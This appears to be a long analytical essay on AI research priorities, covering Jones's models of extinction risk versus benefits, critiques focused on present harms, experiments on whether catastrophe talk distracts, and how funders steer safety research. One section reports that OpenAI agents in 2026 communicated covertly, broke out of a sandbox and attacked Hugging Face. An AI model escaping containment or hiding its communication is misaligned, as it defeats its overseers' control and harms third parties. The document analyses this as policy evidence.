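A grant for research on catastrophic risk could instead pay for AI that helps sick or poor people this decade, or for research on the harm that AI already does. Critics therefore object that prioritizing catastrophic risk forgoes benefits people need soon and neglects present harms. They also object that talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms. A person can accept any one of these three objections without accepting the others.

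### Forgone benefits

Many people feel a stronger duty towards those they can identify, which is one argument for putting present-day uses of AI, such as finding cancers earlier, ahead of safety research. A hospital knows its patients' names, but nobody can ever point to someone whom safety research saved from extinction. The argument is weaker when a funder is paying to develop the cancer software, because the funder can't identify the people either project would save. It is stronger for people who are already ill and may die before a delayed treatment arrives.

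Jones, whose model of spending on safety appeared earlier, has also modelled the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for them. In his simpler model, running an advanced AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by a share *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone. If *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, another year is worthwhile as long as

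δ*v* < *g*.

Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the average American and assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the loss is 0.06 and the gain is 0.10, so people should run the AI. At 2 per cent, the loss is 0.12, so they should switch it off at once.

If running the AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, how long people should run it depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and people should run the AI for 40 years. This makes them 55 times richer if they survive, but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction approaches a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total risk of about 4 per cent.

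Poorer people have more to gain. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of only 2.5 and should accept even the 2 per cent yearly risk, which the average American should refuse. But extinction would kill them both, so neither can make this choice alone.

Medical benefits change the result much more than wealth does. In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they introduce the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, and the yearly death rate may fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

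| γ | AI only makes people richer | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Most of the increase in the last two rows comes from longer lives. Jones discounts later years by 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and deaths take away another 1 per cent. An endless series of equally good years is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years, so a planner could accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25 per cent, even if AI made nobody richer. Greater wealth has a much smaller effect if satisfaction has a ceiling. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent.

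The case for taking a large risk depends on several assumptions. If AI lowered the death rate only to 0.9 per cent, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be about 10 per cent instead of 29. Jones notes that the cutoffs could also be lower for the many people who consider extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Suppose γ is 2, AI would halve the death rate, and the risk today is 20 per cent. That risk is below the cutoff, so using the AI now is better than never using it. But if his formulas are extended to allow a delay, a planner should wait ten years as long as the wait would bring the risk below about 17 per cent. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online extension of his model, reported in an August 2025 correction that some pause was best in certain cases.

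Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. If AI has no medical benefits, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. If AI halves the death rate, Jones finds that a very low discount rate makes a risk of 90 per cent acceptable, because fewer deaths with an unchanged birth rate make the population grow faster forever. In a version of the model with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. Both results depend on the planet being able to support more people. If limited resources meant that longer lives led to fewer births, the total number of years lived would stay the same, and a planner trying to maximise that total would have no reason to take the risk.

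Jones models AI powerful enough to transform the economy, where the same system brings both the benefits and the danger. Software that finds cancers doesn't threaten anyone's survival, so his cutoffs can't show how to divide money between it and safety research. They do show that safety can be a high priority even when the medical benefits are large. Someone who would accept a 20 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives has a strong reason to fund research that lowers the risk to 15 per cent, because those longer lives depend on humanity surviving.

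### Neglected harms

Existing AI can already cause harm. Hiring software that learns from a company's past decisions can repeat any discrimination in those decisions. Face recognition lets a police force track thousands of people, even if it has only enough officers to follow a few. According to TIME, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues study the industry's dependence on poorly paid workers in insecure jobs, many of them in the global South. Gebru thinks talk of sentient machines is part of an effort to hide these workers.

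*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces a paper in which she and Émile P. Torres also criticise the ideas behind the race to build AGI. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of ideologies including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people pursuing AGI. They think the systems being built harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of on a system meant to know everything.

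The origin of a prediction can't show that it is false. Whether an AI system might escape its developers' control doesn't depend on who first worried about it. Origins matter more for value judgements, such as which future would be best, because prejudice can influence them unnoticed. The criticism is therefore more serious for people who want to optimise the far future than for those who only want to prevent extinction.

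The complaint about accountability applies to companies that warn of catastrophe while building the systems they warn about, but not to a charity that pays for DNA screening. Many people who fear catastrophe would also welcome the advice to build tools for defined tasks, since a system that can only read X-rays is unlikely to take over the world.

A related criticism concerns who chooses the priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises rich countries for ranking existential risk first and for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It mentions misinformation in Kenya that predates large language models. Advocates of that ranking can answer that an existential catastrophe would kill Kenyans too. But Kenyans have had little influence over either kind of harm, and if both threaten them, they have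 a claim to a say in research on both.

Some work on present harms could also lower the risk of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI may make other existential risks worse. For example, online falsehoods may lead people to distrust health officials and refuse a vaccine in a pandemic. The paper proposes such mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research.

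This argument gives a funder concerned with catastrophe a reason to work on disinformation and concentrated power. It gives much less reason to work on software that unfairly refuses people mortgages, although a refusal can ruin a family's prospects. So it is only a partial answer to the critics, who think such harms deserve attention for their own sake. A funder who believes society should help the worst off first may reasonably choose to work on the mortgage software even if another project would save more lives in expectation.

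### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for attention to present harms. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will affect society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new capability changes much.

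They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements could show whether it was on course to hit. By contrast, further observation is unlikely to settle whether a nuclear war will break out in the next decade.

Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this risk speculative. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. If AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated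 power matter far more than catastrophic risks, because these harms come from people using AI to advance their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject policies based on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

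In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience over nonproliferation, which would limit who can obtain powerful AI. Some of their measures, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for defenders, would help however AI develops. Others, such as releasing models openly, would spread power more widely but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

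Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with advocates of the priority mostly about regulation. They call compromise over research funding healthy. They ask for more research on neglected questions, such as how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, and for joint studies by researchers who disagree. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

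Calling a risk speculative can even strengthen the case for studying it. Suppose a danger has a 2 per cent chance of being real and would do a trillion dollars of damage, which a 10-billion-dollar defence would prevent. Building the defence now gains 20 − 10 = 10 billion dollars on average. If a study first settled whether the danger was real, people would build the defence only if they needed it, and the average gain would be

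0.02 × (1,000 − 10) = 19.8 billion dollars.

The study would be worth up to 9.8 billion dollars. But asteroids are a favourable case because astronomers know what to measure. Researchers don't agree on what observation would show that the risk of misalignment is zero.

A test can itself do harm, which weakens the argument about the robot. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their conclusions don't cover one of the likelier routes to a catastrophe. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that jobs may change slowly but thinks AI could still transform human life more than any earlier technology.

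The two returned to misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. But they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions can only provide a short time to strengthen defences. They compare such restrictions with the American government's failed attempt to limit encryption software, a technology that later made online banking possible.

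They also admit that resilience requires many institutions to cooperate and that the United States government is bad at this, which is a serious problem for their proposal. If hospitals never receive the money to improve their security, a restriction that one official can impose may reduce the risk more, even though it is a worse policy in principle. Their research recommendations, though, largely agree with the priority. They favour better screening of DNA orders and AI that finds software flaws, both of which Forethought also recommends.

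### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

*Big bang, low bar*, which defends discussion of existential risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords has similarly warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

One version of the distraction argument is that warnings of extinction increase excitement about AI and investment in it, which then distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that this requires the warnings to have caused the investment, and the investment to have reduced efforts against those harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then led to more warnings.

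*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how these narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

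Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
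| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the likelihood that some would appear to be confirmed by chance. After the correction, only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 effect remained statistically significant. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

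The fall of 0.42 points fits the distraction claim and only just missed significance after the correction, but the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Its estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely, at least from reading five headlines once. Years of coverage might have a different effect.

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, and a participant can give both kinds of harm the top rating. But a fund with 100 million dollars that raises its spending on catastrophe from 20 to 30 million has 10 million less for everything else, however much its managers worry about bias. A small number of officials, donors and company executives also control most research budgets, so the average citizen's view may hardly affect how that money is spent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)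 similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Warnings of catastrophe may also increase total funding. If they persuaded a donor who would otherwise have given nothing to AI research, spending on present harms would not fall. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same funders over several years and check whether their grants for work on present harms fell, or grew more slowly, after they took up catastrophic risk. The researchers would also have to track similar funders who did not take it up, because a popular product such as ChatGPT could change everyone's budget at once.

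People who want public support for AI regulation may do better to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for campaign groups, which have an interest in effective messages, but the result is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which participants were more concerned about immediate harm.

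### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Part of the dispute comes from its labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four separate differences:

- Capabilities: whether the research concerns existing AI or much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
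- Certainty: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate about it.
- Extremity: whether it covers effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

All four dimensions are matters of degree. The first two describe what a project studies, while the others often explain why someone chose it. The table places two projects described earlier on these dimensions: Project Glasswing, which uses an Anthropic model to find software flaws, and Critch and Krueger's research agenda on human survival.

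| Dimension | Project Glasswing | Critch and Krueger's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | An existing model | Mainly future systems that nobody could stop |
| Impacts | Repairs within weeks or months | Survival or extinction, at an unknown date |
| Certainty | High that most of the flaws are real | Low |
| Extremity | Usually limited, but severe if attackers disabled a power grid | The greatest possible |

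Critch and Krueger's agenda fits the usual idea of long-term research. Glasswing concerns near-term capabilities and impacts, but people who worry about catastrophe may value it because a successful attack could do extreme damage. A funder with separate near-term and long-term programmes could therefore reject it from both, as too alarming for the near-term programme and too ordinary for the long-term one.

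The labels also make it easy to overlook work on the lasting effects of existing AI. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible, and how applications that need large amounts of personal data are changing expectations of privacy. They focused most of their research on this area because others had neglected it.

They give an example of how the labels cause misunderstanding. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. The two men really disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and useful today, which the survey couldn't settle.

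Clearer labels won't remove every disagreement, because the most extreme problems are often less certain than milder ones, and researchers still have to choose between them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng was making a point about certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought nobody could do productive work on a problem so remote.

### Proposals for common ground

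Some proposals try to reduce the conflict. Baum suggested in 2018 that "presentists", who study existing AI, and "futurists", who study radically more powerful AI, should work together on a shared problem: many AI researchers pay little attention to how their work affects society. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called in 2019 for more attention to the links between present and future concerns. For example, a method for explaining why a model refused someone a loan might later help detect a model that is deceiving its developers.

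*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they support the same policy for different reasons and set those reasons aside. This approach suits urgent problems where the deeper dispute shows no sign of being resolved. It helped countries with very different philosophies adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

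Stix and Maas name four areas where it might work for AI:

- norms about publishing research that others could misuse
- rules for military AI
- protection of public debate against disinformation
- limits on the use of AI to monitor and manipulate people

One person may support the last of these to stop companies from exploiting their customers, and another may support it to stop a government from making its own values permanent, so both can vote for the same law.

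They support their case with two historical examples. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading figures divided nanotechnology researchers, and the field lost a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. These examples are suggestive, but two cases can't show that unity caused the success.

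Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that ignores its members' reasons may break down when AI changes, and may end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They also acknowledge that it may produce only a vague principle, such as "develop AI responsibly", that commits nobody to anything.

Baum's proposal could bring in researchers who currently work on neither kind of harm. The links that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh emphasise could help a funder find projects that both sides value. Stix and Maas offer the best way to pass a law, but two groups that support the same law on disinformation may still compete for the same research grant. Their reasons for supporting the law then matter again, because a funder concerned with catastrophe would fund research on large campaigns that could start a war, while one concerned with fairness might fund research on falsehoods that harm a minority.

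### The AI agents of 2026

Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a definition of long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced than today. In 2017, AI agents escaping their developers' control would have been a clear example, but by the summer of 2026 this had happened. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated secretly through message boards. One wrote, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" before it broke out of its sandbox.

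Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that such an attack was just a matter of time. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. Afterwards, Congress asked questions, two other companies made disclosures, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to "ban superintelligence".

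Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it ridiculous to dismiss the attack as a marketing stunt, as some people did, since the company failed for several days to notice what its models were doing and law enforcement became involved. People can also easily read too much into the agents' messages. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) notes that a message board full of English sentences looks eerily like people talking, though AI models work by mathematics and use English only to communicate.

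On the four dimensions, the attack involved existing systems, had immediate effects and certainly happened, so "long-term" is a misleading name for research on keeping AI agents under control. The attack also gives researchers a real case to study in addition to thought experiments, which partly answers Ng's complaint that nobody could work productively on the problem.

The attack doesn't settle how extreme the danger is. 80,000 Hours accepts that the incidents did no significant damage, but thinks a loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The attack could also be seen as what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident", a failure that people should expect in any complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another, such as a nuclear power station. An engineer who sees it this way would want better sandboxes, monitoring and incident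 reports. Someone who expects much more capable agents soon would also want research on whether any sandbox could contain such agents.

A survey of experts gives another reason to stop sorting risks by date. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, often called a long-term concern, tied with the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6 per cent. Since all the answers were about the same period, the experts can't have disagreed only about when the harm would come.

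## How funders and developers steer research

The case for directing AI research towards reducing catastrophic risk depends on funders being able to change what companies and scientists study. Much of the evidence on whether they can comes from medicine and energy, where economists have studied what draws researchers to a subject and how much it costs to redirect them.

### Why markets may undersupply protection

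Preventing a pandemic is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay. A company therefore can't charge everyone it protects the way it charges customers for an AI model. Developers also bear only a small part of the damage if someone uses their model to release a virus, so they have too little reason to prevent such misuse.

Suppose a developer has one team and must choose between two projects that cost the same. A shopping assistant would be worth $60 million to society, and the developer could collect half of that, or $30 million. Software that screens DNA orders would be worth $300 million, but the developer could collect 5 per cent, or $15 million. The developer would build the shopping assistant, although the screening software is worth five times as much to society. A grant of slightly more than $15 million for the screening software would change its decision.

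*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) gives five reasons why companies may develop the wrong technologies. Some technologies help or harm people who neither make nor buy them. Some attract more research than their value justifies because they have higher markups (a larger gap between price and production cost). Researchers may prefer whatever brings the most prestige. Companies ignore effects on inequality, and they may crowd into one approach because nobody coordinates a move to a better one. Acemoglu's example of a high markup is a melanoma drug that sold for $120,000 per treatment and extended life by about four months. Preventive medicine seems to have lower markups, even where it does more good.

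Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, still thinks companies and scientists are better than governments at experimenting. He focuses on markups and effects on outsiders because economists can measure them, so a government can correct the incentives without guessing which project will succeed. Using data from earlier studies, he finds suggestive evidence of large distortions in industrial automation, health care and energy.

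Acemoglu's reasoning also applies to catastrophic risk, but that risk is harder to measure. A government can tax carbon because scientists can estimate the damage from each tonne. Nobody has a similar estimate of how much risk a new AI model adds or a screening tool removes. Funders therefore have to judge individual projects, which is close to "picking winners", something Acemoglu notes governments have often failed at. He also cites research finding that the US Defense Department's traditional research contracts became less effective over time, while more open-ended support for new areas produced more successful innovations.

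His model suggests why a small field may stay small. If *S* scientists work on a technology, the amount they invent is

*N* = η*S*^(1/(1 − δ)),

where η is their basic productivity and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much they benefit from having others in the same field. If δ is 0, a scientist is equally productive in a field of any size. If δ is 0.5, then *N* = η*S*², and a scientist in a field of 100 people invents ten times as much as one in a field of 10. New scientists then have a good reason to join the larger field. If AI safety works this way, a funder who doubles the number of safety researchers also makes each of them more productive, and the field may keep growing after the grants end.

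### What it costs to move a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which let most applicants choose their own subject but also invite proposals on narrow topics, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each invitation he studied offered roughly $2 million to $3 million. Myers compared the sum on offer with how closely the topic resembled each scientist's earlier work, and inferred the cost of changing direction from who applied.

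Getting scientists to change their research was expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, says that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that even a small change requires four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Both figures predate the published paper, whose abstract says only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding".

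Similarity to earlier work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also tested whether the grants changed what scientists later published. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the NIH's requested topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

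So funders can steer scientists, but probably not for long with a single grant. The $4 million cost is less discouraging than it looks, because the money also pays for research. According to the published paper, targeted grants may also attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost. AI researchers may be cheaper to redirect than biomedical scientists, who often depend on specialised laboratories, but this can't be confirmed from Myers's data.

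His results suggest that AI safety funders should look for people whose skills already fit. For example, a cryptographer who studies how to verify a secret computation might need to change very little to study how inspectors could verify compliance with an AI treaty. Students may be even cheaper to fund for this work, since they haven't yet specialised.

### Four ways to speed up an application

A funder can try to speed up a particular application instead of changing scientists' careers. Forethought recommends four ways to do this: supplying data and tests, building on existing models, directing computing power, and removing obstacles unrelated to AI.

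Developers need examples to train a model on and a reliable way to score it. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes a grant to OpenADMET, which will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules and run blind competitions to predict it. Better predictions could help drug companies, since about 90 per cent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. AlphaFold2, the AI system that transformed protein structure prediction, is a good precedent because it learned from a public database and proved itself in an open competition. To prevent catastrophe, Forethought suggests collecting examples of mistaken decisions and building benchmarks for negotiation software. A popular benchmark can influence many companies at little cost, but it can also misdirect them, since some safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability.

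Developers can also improve an existing model by training it further or adding scaffolding, software that gives the model tools, memory or a sequence of steps to follow. The Decoder reports that GPT-Rosalind, the specialised model in OpenAI's biodefence programme, reasons about molecules and genes better than the company's ordinary models. The next general model may make such improvements obsolete, but Forethought points out that the improved model may first help produce data for later systems.

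Computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research, because a project with more chips could run more automated researchers. Company executives control much of the computing power, so persuading one of them could achieve more than a large donation. OpenAI already pays for selected biodefence teams to use GPT-Rosalind.

Some obstacles to using AI lie outside the technology, such as poor user interfaces, worries about privacy and institutions that aren't ready for a new tool. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits to explore AI, using any product they choose or none. These non-profits work on matters such as housing advice, the arts and local news rather than catastrophes, but the same kind of grant could help a small hospital prepare to use software that detects outbreaks.

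A funder should work on whichever obstacle will take longest to remove. Suppose the data for an outbreak detector will be ready in month 10, the computing power in month 14 and the hospitals in month 20. Getting the data six months sooner wouldn't help, because the detector can't be used until the hospitals are ready. Preparing the hospitals six months sooner would bring the detector into use in month 14.

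### What funders promised in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has made the largest promise. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the next year, for purposes that also include jobs and community programmes. That is far more than the $7.6 million it gave in 2024, according to tax records cited by Observer (2026), but at $1 billion a year it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

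Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, wrote in a 2026 essay that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising over $130 million in resilience grants, but he didn't name the recipients. On 1 October the Foundation's home page still presented the essay as the latest news on resilience. By then the Foundation had announced more than $225 million in health grants, including $100 million in April and over $125 million for public health data in September.

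Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, an alignment non-profit founded the month before. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power the group needs. Resolution plans to use AI to speed up theoretical work and experiments, or else to find out why alignment is hard.

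The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, which supports many smaller teams. In February OpenAI promised the fund $7.5 million, bringing its total to over £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The projects come from fields such as cryptography, economics and game theory, so the fund can recruit people who already have relevant skills, an approach Myers's results support.

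| Funder | Sum | Purpose | Conditions or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | No deadline |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Several programmes | About one year from March 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $225 million | Health | Announced in April and September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | AI resilience | Not yet final when announced |
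| Coefficient Giving | $160 million | Resolution's alignment research | $52 million is conditional |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million ($34 million) | Independent alignment research | Usually up to £1 million a project |
| Coefficient Giving | $4.5 billion | Global health charities | 2026 to 2028 |

The last row shows that a funder can take catastrophic AI risk seriously without spending most of its money on it. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced on 30 November that Coefficient and its partner foundation would give much more to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health programmes. Coefficient has committed $1 billion for 2026 alone. In September it was on track to give away about $2 billion that year, so global health will probably receive about half.

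### The comparison with industry spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The Foundation's first resilience grants, the Resolution grant and the Alignment Project add up to about $324 million. That is 0.04 per cent of the companies' planned spending, or about four hours' worth.

This comparison can't show how much the world spends on safety or how much it should. Capital spending pays for data centres and equipment that companies also use for email, shopping and medical research, and some of that equipment runs safety experiments. The $324 million leaves out the companies' own safety teams and most other grants, and it includes money that recipients may spend over several years. Theoretical research mainly needs money for salaries, so it can make progress with far less equipment than training a large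 model requires.

The ratio also doesn't measure what another dollar would achieve. If a company spends $10 million testing a $10 billion data centre for faults, the ratio is one to a thousand whether the tests are thorough or useless.

The comparison does show that donors can't outbid the companies for chips or staff. Resolution says it pays well above academic and non-profit salaries but won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. If the four companies moved 0.1 per cent of their planned spending to computing power for safety research, they would add $725 million, over twice the three sums combined. The OpenAI Foundation's board is unusual because it also controls OpenAI and could influence how the company uses its computing power.

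### Grants that replace other money

A grant may pay for work that someone else would have funded. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a safety group that would otherwise have raised $8 million elsewhere. The group gains only $2 million, and the other donors keep $8 million. The field gains $6 million in total if they spend half of that on other safety projects, but only $2 million if they spend it all outside the field.

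Berger claims that organisations such as Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, clearly wouldn't exist without charitable money. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for the early years, when few other donors cared about AI safety. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which is good evidence that outside experts were useful.

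Grant-makers disagree about how many good projects still lack money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) says that at Coefficient he regularly saw promising proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. In an earlier comment, Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at the same organisation, also complained of too few staff, but said his team found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start when it looked for missed opportunities. Both can be right if good ideas are common but need help to become projects. Hazell says grant-makers give this help by finding founders and suggesting new programmes.

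Global health shows how returns can fall as funding grows. In July, Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell, about as much as GiveWell expected to grant in all of 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). GiveWell had lowered its threshold that year from eight times its benchmark to six, so the weakest grants it accepts may do a quarter less good per dollar than before. AI safety funders have no similar benchmark, so they might not notice when extra grants stop being worthwhile.

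### Too few people

Hazell estimates, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He expects them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or at least $17 million to $33 million each. Hiring more grantmakers could therefore improve how money already promised by donors is spent. Able researchers are also scarce. In July, the magazine Asterisk hosted a debate on AI philanthropy between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which raised the question of whether enough talented people could be found to use the money.

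High salaries may only move safety researchers from one employer to another. If a new institute hires 60 people, and 40 of them leave safety groups that can't replace them, the field gains 20 researchers. Berger says government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, so they may be among the groups that lose researchers. Part of Resolution's grant depends on hiring, which protects Coefficient from paying for unfilled positions but doesn't show whether the hires increase the total number of safety researchers.

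Training programmes can increase the supply of AI safety researchers. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student project that became one such programme, MATS, whose first group had five fellows. According to Berger, whom Hazell quotes, MATS now trains groups of about 100 several times a year, and it reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Some would have entered the field anyway, and MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so its success partly reflects whom it admits. Even so, training researchers this way looks much cheaper than paying established scientists $4 million each to change the direction of their research.

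### Money that depends on AI companies

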